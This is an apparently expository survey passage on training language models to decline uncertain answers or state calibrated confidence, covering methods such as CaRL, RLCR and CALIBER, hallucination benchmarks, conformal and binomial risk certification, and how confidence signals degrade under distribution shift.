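A refusal still beats this average only when the average is negative, which happens when fewer than 50% of the attempts were right.

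The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. "Unadmitted" is the share of unsolved puzzles on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Training used only Countdown, so the Sudoku results show whether the model also learned to decline on a puzzle it wasn't trained on.

| Training | Countdown solved | Countdown unadmitted | Sudoku solved | Sudoku unadmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 89.4% |
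| New reward, no added refusals | 62.7% | 99.0% | 44.6% | 86.0% |
| Imitating good answers and refusals | 59.1% | 17.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| CaRL | 61.0% | 7.0% | 46.3% | 43.0% |

With CaRL, wrong answers fell from about 26% to about 3% of all Countdown puzzles. On Sudoku they fell by about half, with almost no loss of correct solutions. The model that had only imitated examples gave few wrong Sudoku answers because it declined nearly every puzzle, and it solved none. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the new reward worked fairly well without the added refusals. The model did not admit 23% of its Countdown failures, and CaRL reduced that to 1%.

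Countdown is a favourable test because a model can check each candidate expression with simple arithmetic. GPQA's science questions allow no such check, so the results there are more interesting. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA fell from 59.9% to 58.3% after CaRL. Guan and colleagues also report a score that gives half credit for refusals, which implies that the model declined about 19% of the questions. If it had declined that many at random, accuracy would have fallen by about 11 points. It fell by less than 2 points, which suggests that the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

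### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that refuses to answer when it is unsure applies its own confidence threshold. A quiz player may be happy with an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while a pharmacist may want 99%. If the model instead states an accurate probability, each user can choose a threshold.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared error of the confidence:

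$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest, at $p^2$, when a model states its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.45 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

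Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This isn't true of every reward for honest confidence. Suppose the squared error were replaced with the logarithmic score, which adds $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. A model with an honest 50% confidence would then expect a reward of $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19. It would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state zero confidence, for a reward of exactly 0. Under RLCR, the deliberately wrong answer also gets 0, but the answer with an honest 50% confidence gets 0.25 on average.

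RLCR's reward is also higher for a model that distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. If it always states its overall accuracy, 60%, it is perfectly calibrated and earns an average reward of 0.36. If it instead states 90% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, it earns (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. In general, the extra reward equals the variance of the success probability across questions. But the formula doesn't guarantee that training will find this better solution, and it can't supply information the model lacks.

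Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA's multi-document questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. Compared with ordinary training, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary training. RLCR therefore made confidence far more accurate on average, but only moderately good at identifying errors. Its calibration was considerably worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ordinarily trained model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72, but had a calibration error of 0.36.

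### Confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR has the model state its confidence once, after the answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has it state one confidence before the reasoning starts and another after the answer, and trains each towards a different target. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets it right six times. Before the reasoning starts, nothing distinguishes the right attempts from the wrong ones, so the target for all eight is 6/8, or 75%. The second confidence is about the particular attempt, so its target is 100% for the six right answers and 0% for the two wrong ones. The reward adds a squared-error score for each confidence to the usual point for a right answer.

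When Finlay and colleagues first trained both at once, the early confidence estimates collapsed to a handful of values. All eight attempts have the same early target, so their early estimates barely differ and GRPO has little to compare. The researchers fixed this by training the early estimate alone first, for 400 of the 500 training steps with a 7-billion-parameter model.

On mathematics problems with numerical answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's final confidence had a calibration error of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.092 and 0.75 for RLCR. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods were about equal, with errors of 0.022 and 0.029 and AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.81. Accuracy was within a point of RLCR's for both models. Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report, so all of these figures are probably slightly better than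 they would be on new problems.

An experiment tested whether the choice of targets matters by swapping them. The swap raised the larger model's calibration error from 0.022 to 0.087. It made little difference to the smaller model on mathematics, but it raised both models' calibration error on three unfamiliar benchmarks.

The second estimate, made after reasoning, differed little from the first. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5 points when it was right and lowered it by 4 points when it was wrong. Its confidence therefore came mostly from the question rather than from the process of answering it.

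### How often do current models decline?

AA-Omniscience tests whether models decline when they don't know a fact. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version from the company that runs the test, defines the hallucination rate as

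$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, which include those it declined to answer. A model that got 99% of questions right and the other 1% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 1% of its answers were wrong.

Declining more often lowers the rate quickly. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 300 wrong and declines 100, its rate is 300/(300 + 100), or 75%. If it also declines 200 of the questions it was getting wrong, the rate falls to 25%, although it gets no more questions right. Declining at random lowers the rate too. A model that gets 60% of questions right and 40% wrong has a rate of 100%. If it declines half of all questions at random, it gets 20% wrong and declines 50%, so its rate falls to 20/70, or 29%.

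The benchmark's net score guards against this by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and ignoring refusals. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, declining at random in the last example cuts it from 20 to 10.

The lowest hallucination rates listed by Artificial Analysis are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Gemini 4 Carbon also has the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Under the same assumption about the net score, these figures imply the approximate breakdown below.

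| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 knows more of the answers, but it gives wrong answers about four times as often. Argon's 4% also looks less impressive because its net score isn't among the top three. If that score is 46 or lower, Argon answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

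High accuracy and frequent guessing also went together on the first version of the test. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%. Its hallucination rate was 86%, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post that cites the company's figures. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, because v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

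Kalai and colleagues worried that special tests of hallucination would have little influence while the main rankings rewarded guessing. That has started to change, because AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's rise in the index partly to fewer hallucinations. But if a net score subtracts one point for each error, a model trained to maximise it should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, which is far too low a threshold for a question about a drug dose.

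## How do selective prediction guarantees compare with numerical error bounds?

The right confidence threshold depends on how costly a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a system that may decline. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost $\varepsilon$, a number between 0 and 1. If $r(x)$ is the probability that the answer to question $x$ is wrong, answering costs $r(x)$ on average, so the system should

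$$\text{answer if } r(x) < \varepsilon, \qquad \text{decline if } r(x) > \varepsilon.$$

If a wrong answer about a drug dose is a hundred times as bad as having to ask a pharmacist, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the system should answer only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. The exam penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose lead to the same rule, with a confidence threshold of $1-\varepsilon$.

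Often nobody can say what penalty a refusal should carry. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) considers two alternatives: maximise coverage while keeping selective risk below a limit, or minimise selective risk at a given coverage. It proves that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's. The system ranks questions by $r(x)$, answers those below a cut-off, and chooses at random whether to answer those exactly at it. So a signal that ranks questions correctly is enough, even if it is badly calibrated.

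However, the cut-off can be higher than the limit on selective risk, because that limit applies to the average error rate of the answered questions. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error on half of its questions and a 9% chance on the rest. Under a 5% limit on selective risk, it can answer everything, because the average is 5%. With a refusal penalty of 0.05, it would decline the riskier half.

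El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call the exchange of coverage for accuracy the risk-coverage trade-off. At one extreme the system answers everything, and at the other it never makes an error. They show that the error-free extreme is achievable if the right rule is on a finite list of candidates. The system discards every candidate that gets a training example wrong, then answers only when all the remaining candidates agree. With enough training examples, it declines very little. But for some infinite families, even simple ones such as linear classifiers, they construct a case in which the system must decline everything to guarantee zero error. Practical systems therefore usually allow errors up to a small limit, which requires showing that the actual error rate is below it.

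### Certifying a threshold

Chow's rule assumes that $r(x)$ is known. In practice, an engineer has a warning signal and a calibration set. Suppose she fixes a threshold before testing it on 500 calibration questions. The system answers 200 of them and gets 4 wrong, so coverage is 40% and the observed risk is 2%.

Four errors may have been good luck. To allow for that, she finds the true risk $b$ at which four or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

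$$\sum_{j=0}^{4} \binom{200}{j}\, b^{\,j}(1-b)^{200-j} = 0.05.$$

The solution is about 4.5%, more than twice the observed figure, so she can be 95% confident that the selective risk is below that level. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) use this bound in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* and note that no tighter one is possible in this setting.

If the system makes no errors on $n$ accepted answers, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = 0.05$. Certifying a risk of 1% then takes 299 accepted answers, or 473 if one of them is wrong. Certifying a risk of 0.1% takes about 3,000 accepted answers with no errors. At 40% coverage, getting 300 accepted answers requires 750 calibration questions with known answers.

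The 95% refers to the random draw of the calibration set. If many engineers each drew their own set and computed a limit this way, at most about one in twenty would get a limit below the true risk.

### Choosing among many thresholds

Engineers usually try many thresholds and, among those that seem safe, keep the one with the highest coverage. This favours thresholds that look safe on the calibration set by chance. If 20 thresholds were all slightly too risky and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Real thresholds accept overlapping sets of answers, so the figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

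The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of thresholds tested. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep that number small with a binary search, which tries only nine thresholds for 500 calibration questions. Each threshold must then pass at the 0.56% level, which raises the upper limit on the error rate for 4 errors in 200 answers from 4.5% to 6.1%.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that avoids the correction. The engineer fixes an order in advance, usually from strict to lenient, tests each threshold at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. She can then use any threshold that passed. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The drawback is that a very strict threshold accepts few answers, and even 58 answers with no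 errors are too few to certify a 5% risk. The order therefore has to start at a threshold that accepts enough answers, and a few confident errors among them can end the search immediately.

Published guarantees are worth recomputing. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a 1% risk limit, with 99.9% confidence, for an image classifier calibrated on about 5,000 images. The classifier met that limit on a separate test set, answering 79% of the images with an error rate of 0.92%. But their calibration figures imply about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images. For those numbers, their own formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5%, not the 0.99% they report, so the calibration data don't support 99.9% confidence in the 1% limit.

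A certificate may also bound something other than the error rate. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, report 77% coverage at 2% risk across eight datasets. Their signal measures how much more probable the answer's tokens are under the model than under a generic baseline. The 2% risk was measured in experiments and is not guaranteed, because the main theorem bounds the average of this signal, and the threshold is set without using the target risk or whether the calibration answers were right.

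### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others began developing in the late 1990s, returns a range or a set of answers instead of declining to answer. To see how the most common version works, suppose a model estimates the cost of car repairs.

1. Take 99 past repairs with known costs and compute the gap between the model's estimate and the true cost of each.
2. Sort the gaps and take the 95th smallest, say $400.
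3. For a new repair, report the model's estimate plus or minus $400.

The gap for the new repair exceeds the 95th smallest old gap at most 5% of the time, by the same ranking argument as in Xie and colleagues' stopping rule. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) call these gaps residuals in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Unlike the residual of an equation, these residuals require the true answer, so we can't compute the one for the new repair until the bill arrives.

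The argument assumes exchangeability. As *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines it, the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new one must stay the same under any reordering. In symbols, for every permutation $\pi$ of the numbers from 1 to $n+1$,

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}) \ \text{ and }\ (Z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, Z_{\pi(n+1)})$$

have the same distribution, where $Z_{n+1}$ is the new example. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, and so do names drawn from a hat without replacement. Last year's repairs and this year's don't if prices have risen.

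Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to other kinds of error. For a system that may decline, the loss on a question can be 1 if it gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or declines. The engineer then chooses the most lenient threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration questions and $\alpha$ is the limit. The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the system gets the new question wrong. With 500 questions and a 2% limit, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers. The next question then has at most a 2% chance of getting a wrong answer.

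*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this probability is an average over the calibration set and the new question. An unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold with a risk above 2%, and the theorem doesn't limit how often that happens. The binomial method does limit it, which matters to an engineer who has only one calibration set.

The limit also applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, not of answers given. If the system answers only 40% of questions, wrong answers to 2% of all questions make up 5% of its answers. Conformal risk control can't simply use selective risk as its loss, because the proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, and selective risk can rise. In the ten-answer example, raising the agreement threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased selective risk from 12.5% to 16.7%. Angelopoulos and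 colleagues show that when the loss can rise, the true risk can be far above the limit.

Newer methods rewrite the goal. Selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$\Pr[\text{answers and is wrong}] - \alpha\,\Pr[\text{answers}] \le 0,$$

which involves only averages over all questions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one method, LEC, that works with this inequality, and another, COIN, that uses upper confidence limits on the error rate among accepted answers.

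### What a weak signal costs

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applied such guarantees to six open language models on eight datasets, with tasks such as answering trivia questions and extracting names from text. On one set of trivia questions, five of the models gave wrong answers 44.1% of the time on average. Suppose the limit on selective risk is 10%. Out of 1,000 questions, such a model gets 559 right, and 559 right answers can be accompanied by at most 62 wrong ones. Even with a perfect signal, it would have to decline the other 379. In general, if the model's error rate without declining is $\mu$, it must decline at least

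$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of all questions. On a harder set of factual questions, with 80.4% wrong, the minimum was 78%.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, signal and error limit, with limits of up to 20%, and could certify 51 of them using the simplest statistical bound and 80 using the most efficient. The models weren't trained for long reasoning. A model that makes fewer errors would have to decline fewer questions to stay within the same limit.

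The next table shows how coverage depends on the signal for a hypothetical model that is right 70% of the time, with selective risk held to 5%. The table assumes that the signal follows one bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong ones.

| AUROC of the signal | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.64 | 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 49% |
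| 0.95 | 63% |
| 1 | 74% |

Many of the confidence scores and probes that researchers have tested on language models have an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8. In this example, a valid threshold on such a signal keeps the error rate low by declining more than 80% of questions, and nearly all of them when the AUROC is near 0.6. Certifying the threshold would also take a lot of data. At an AUROC of 0.7, collecting just 59 accepted answers would take nearly 5,000 calibration questions. These figures depend on the shape of the curves, so a real signal with a distinct group of very safe answers could do much better than the table suggests.

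Experiments with models that describe images show the same effect. *IntroConformal* (2026) compared two signals under the same guarantee, and both kept the error rate below the limit. One often did so by declining a large share of responses, while the other declined far fewer. A report that a system met its risk limit is therefore hard to interpret without the system's coverage.

### Why there is no useful guarantee for each question

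Barber and colleagues illustrate the weakness of an average guarantee with a doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug. Even if 95% of the predictions are right, they could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. Each patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them.

Vovk explains in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that exact validity for each individual case is usually unachievable. For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues state that if a method guarantees 95% coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data, its intervals have infinite average length whenever cases never repeat exactly. This is because a new case may be exceptional in a way that none of the calibration cases reveal, much like the spike that defeats numerical integration.

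Estimating a reasoning model's competence on a new question is the kind of problem that Barber (2020) studies in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, where each outcome is yes or no. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of success on every question, while a second always succeeds on half of the questions and always fails on the rest, in a pattern that nobody can detect. If each calibration question appears only once, the results look the same for both models. An interval that is valid for the second model must usually contain 0 or 1, because those are its true probabilities of success. Since the method can't distinguish the two models, it must give equally wide intervals for the first.

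Barber's formula gives the minimum average width of a 95% interval when competence is the same on every question. The minimum is 95 of the 100 percentage points if competence is 50%, 75 points if it is 90%, and 10 points if it is 99%. These minimums don't shrink as the calibration set grows.

There are two ways around this result. One is to ask the same question many times and count the right answers, but that requires knowing the right answer. The other is to assume that competence varies smoothly between similar questions, so that nearby calibration questions are informative. Error bounds for numerical integration need a similar assumption, such as a limit on the fourth derivative. The assumption is much harder to justify for questions in words, because a small change in wording can make a question far harder.

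### Guarantees for groups

A compromise is to require 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method can do this much better than one that requires 99.5% coverage overall. The stricter requirement is enough because even if every failure falls within one such group, 0.5% of the population is at most 5% of that group. But it usually makes the intervals much wider.

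The engineer can get a guarantee for each of a modest number of groups named in advance, such as law, medicine and history questions, by calibrating each group separately. This requires more data. Certifying a 1% risk in each of ten subjects takes about 3,000 accepted answers without an error, instead of 300. If she wants 95% confidence that all ten certificates are valid, she needs 528 per subject. The groups may overlap, but Barber and colleagues show that if the collection of groups is too rich for the size of the calibration set, the guarantee again becomes no better than the 99.5% requirement.

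Vovk also describes guarantees that hold separately for each possible true answer. Suppose a model checks contracts for a clause that appears in 2% of them. It could miss the clause every time and still be right on 98% of contracts. A separate guarantee for the contracts that contain the clause would prevent this.

Group guarantees still limit only the average error rate within each group, so a model could meet a 5% limit for law questions even if every answer it gave about an obscure area of tax law was wrong.

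### Comparison with a numerical bound

The table compares a rigorous numerical bound, of the kind that interval arithmetic provides, with a threshold certified by the binomial method.

| | Rigorous numerical bound | Certified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The size of the error | The share of answers that are wrong |
| What it covers | One particular solution | The average over accepted answers |
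| Chance that it's wrong | None, if the software and hardware work as specified | Up to 5%, from the draw of the calibration set |
| Main assumption | The program has the right equation or formula | New questions come from the same source as the calibration questions |
| Can the user check it? | The program checks the theorem's conditions for each problem | Not from a single new question |
| Result on a hard problem | A wide bound, or none | Usually a refusal, but sometimes a confident error |

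The biggest practical difference is whether the assumptions can be checked for each new problem. For a linear system, the program tests whether $\|I - RA\|$ is below 1 and returns no bound if the test fails. No similar calculation on a new question can show that it is exchangeable with the calibration set, because exchangeability depends on where the questions come from. An engineer can audit the system by marking a sample of recent answers, but she will detect a change only after some users have received wrong answers.

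A certified threshold is more like the ordinary error estimates of adaptive integration, which can also fail without warning. Gonnet measured how often these estimates fail on a set of test functions. Like results on a calibration set, those failure rates apply to cases similar to the ones tested and guarantee nothing about any particular integral.

Subdividing an interval can narrow a numerical bound until it is useful. In selective prediction, more calibration questions bring the certified limit closer to the true risk, so the gap between 2% and 4.5% in the example would shrink, but they don't make a weak signal better at identifying errors. That requires a better signal or a more accurate model.

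Statistical guarantees work where numerical bounds don't, because they need no equation, no distance between answers and no access to the model's internals. They apply to a question about a surname as well as to one about an integral. Engineers can also ensure that the main assumption, exchangeability, holds in the common case where all the inputs are available in advance. For example, a firm with a fixed archive of 10,000 contracts can select 500 at random for lawyers to check, and those 500 are exchangeable with the rest. A public chatbot's developers can't sample this way, because its future questions depend on who uses it and what they ask.

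## What happens to these signals when the questions change?

A certified threshold is reliable only while the questions users ask resemble the calibration questions. Suppose a system's accepted answers are wrong 2% of the time on easy questions and 20% of the time on hard ones. When hard questions supply 10% of the accepted answers, the selective risk is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%.$$

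If their share rises to 50%, the risk rises to 11%, even though the model and the threshold stay the same. A system certified for a 5% limit would then make more than twice as many errors as allowed.

A good signal reduces this effect by rejecting most of the hard questions. Suppose the threshold lets through 80% of easy questions but only 20% of hard ones. If hard questions go from 10% to 50% of users' questions, the risk rises from 2.5% to 5.6%.

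### Topic, difficulty and format

Distribution shift is any difference between the questions that engineers tuned a signal on and those it meets in use. If group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the accepted answers and has an error rate $r_g$, then

$$\text{selective risk} = \sum_g w_g\, r_g.$$

A shift in the questions can change the shares, the error rates or both. In the first example, a change in difficulty altered only the shares, so anyone who knew the two error rates could have predicted the new risk. A new topic is harder to plan for. If a system calibrated on chemistry and history starts to get tax law questions, the calibration set can't be used to estimate its error rate on them.

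Even when the questions stay the same, a new prompt can change both how often a model is right and what a given confidence means. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tests this with Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, using the probability the model gives its chosen option as the warning signal. The limit on selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, was 10%. Rewording the prompt in formal academic language barely changed the risk, from 7.3% to 7.8%. Asking for explicit reasoning steps raised it to 20.3% under the old threshold, even though coverage, the share of questions answered, fell from 87% to 67%. A new threshold, calibrated on answers to the new prompt, lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell to 36%.

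### A threshold set on easy questions

The same researchers set a threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a harder mix in which half were hard and 17% were easy. Over many random splits, Qwen3-4B's selective risk averaged 9.9%, just inside the limit, but exceeded the limit in 47% of trials.

Without any shift, it exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, more than the intended 5%. Part of that excess probably comes from choosing the most lenient of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried, and part from random variation in the test sets.

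In this experiment, a question counted as "hard" if Qwen3-4B gave its chosen option a low probability. This makes the test partly circular, because a shift towards hard questions is also a shift towards questions with low confidence. When difficulty was ranked by another model's score instead, the share of trials over the limit fell to 31% for Qwen3-4B but rose for the two other models tested, from 32% to 36% and from 15% to 39%. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the circular definition.

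The definition of difficulty matters even more in their most extreme test, which sets the threshold using only easy questions and then applies it only to hard ones. When the model's own confidence defined difficulty, the system declined every hard question. The definition guaranteed this, because every hard question had lower confidence than any easy one, so the result isn't evidence of good caution. When another model's score defined difficulty, Qwen3-4B answered some of the hard questions and got 23.3% of those wrong, more than double the limit.

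A shift from hard questions to easy ones is safe but wasteful. With difficulty again defined by the model's own confidence, the system declined every easy question when its threshold had been set on hard ones. With a threshold set on easy questions, it would have answered all of them with an error rate of 0.8%.

Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced violations under the harder mix to at most 2% of trials for two of the three models. But the paper's full group method helped mainly because the models answered fewer questions. A single threshold, set strictly enough that the models answered the same number of questions, protected the worst-off group about equally well in five of six comparisons.

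### What trained confidence tracks

Training can make a model's confidence much more accurate, but the improvement may not carry over to new topics. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy before answering. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without a chain of thought.

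This design let the researchers read two quantities directly from the probabilities of the options. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its output consistency is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j,$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

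Accuracy and consistency can be very different. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. Its confidence would reveal this error if it tracked accuracy, but not if it tracked consistency.

Yax and colleagues kept whole topics out of the training data. For example, they trained models on subjects such as surgery and pharmacology, then tested them on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics. For a probe on the fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.73.

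The average combines subjects with different results. On the medical test questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). This confidence was high when the model reliably picked the right option, but also on many questions where it reliably picked a wrong one. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

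Yax and colleagues attribute this to how far the test questions were from the training questions. The arithmetic models were tested on multiplication by a one-digit number, after training that included multiplication by larger numbers and one-digit addition and subtraction. Ophthalmology has much less in common with surgery. When the researchers gave the arithmetic models science and medical questions, confidence switched to tracking consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tended to be closer to consistency the further a question was from the nearest training questions (correlation 0.49).

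Consistency tracking appeared early in training on every dataset. With more training on science and medicine, the models learned their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but their confidence on the test topics still followed consistency more closely. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect how concentrated its own beliefs are on any question, but learns its success rate topic by topic, as an outside observer would. Moving the probe to the middle of the network preserved consistency tracking and removed most of the advantage of accuracy tracking on arithmetic, so the consistency result is not just a side effect of placing the probe next to the model's output.

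Trained confidence is still useful on unfamiliar topics, where its correlation with accuracy is high, at 0.81. Its main weakness there is confident errors, which agreement also misses. Distance may be only part of the explanation. Arithmetic was the only subject on which accuracy tracking carried over to the test topics, and its difficulty varies regularly with the number of digits. A reasoning model might do better, because a long chain of thought can contain signs of trouble that the option probabilities don't.

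### Honest-confidence training outside mathematics

Reasoning models trained to state honest confidence also do worse on unfamiliar questions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR, which rewards accurate confidence as well as right answers. They tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others covering reading, general knowledge and logic. The table shows six of them.

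| Benchmark | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91% | 8 | 0.76 |
| AIME 2026 (harder competition mathematics) | 48% | 23 | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 66% | 20 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 55% | 23 | 0.82 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 21% | 48 | 0.77 |
| WebQuestions (short factual questions) | 25% | 56 | 0.69 |

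Calibration error averaged 14.5 points on the mathematics benchmarks and 31.2 on the others, while average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.69. Almost all of the error outside mathematics was overconfidence, so the model's average confidence on WebQuestions must have been around 80%, although it was right only a quarter of the time.

The AIME result shows that a shift can damage calibration without damaging discrimination. The model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones very well, probably because AIME mixes problems it nearly always solves with problems it almost never does. Only the level of confidence was wrong, and an engineer could compensate for that by moving the threshold. But choosing the new threshold would require some AIME problems with known answers.

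RLCR was still better than no training. The original model had a calibration error of 46.9 points outside mathematics and an AUROC of 0.66. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the remaining error to the narrow range of confidence values the model states. Before RLCR, they add a training stage whose examples are spread evenly across the confidence scale. This cut the average error outside mathematics from 31.2 to 18.2 points. On WebQuestions the error fell from 56 to 36 points, which is still far too high for a user to rely on the stated confidence.

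### Signals that held up better

Agreement between a model's answers involves no training, so it depends less on new questions resembling old ones. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested open reasoning models on mathematics and general questions in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They also developed a substitute for agreement that takes less computation, because the model answers each new question only once. To set it up, they have the model answer several hundred questions twice and record whether each pair of answers matches. They then fit a rising step function that converts a signal from a single answer, such as its token probabilities, into an expected rate of agreement.

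The table shows average calibration error when the tuning questions came from the same dataset as the test questions and when they came from a different one. The learned score replaces token probabilities with a small classifier trained on the model's activations.

| Signal | Mathematics, same | Mathematics, different | General questions, same | General questions, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
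| Token probabilities, untuned | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, tuned | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, tuned | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement across 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

The untuned signals barely change, because they were never fitted to a particular set of questions. The tuned signals lose much of their advantage. On mathematics, token probabilities tuned on a different dataset did worse than untuned ones. The learned score degraded less, but its error still roughly doubled.

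Across tests that included changes to the language of the problems, agreement had an average error of 0.074, compared with 0.175 for untuned token probabilities and 0.236 for stated confidence. However, agreement's error on general questions was 0.14, which is not small, and measuring it takes a hundred runs per question. Zollo and colleagues also caution that a model can be consistently wrong.

The best signal on familiar questions can become worse than others when the questions change. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained small models to extract the names of people, organisations and places from US company filings, then tested them on financial news and general tweets. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the probability of the whole output was the best signal on filings, with an AUROC of 0.84, but it fell to 0.66 on news and 0.63 on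 tweets. The probability of just the tokens in the extracted name fell less, from 0.80 on filings to 0.69 on news and 0.72 on tweets. This is probably because the whole output includes brackets and labels, which the model writes with near certainty whatever the text, and these obscure its uncertainty about the name.

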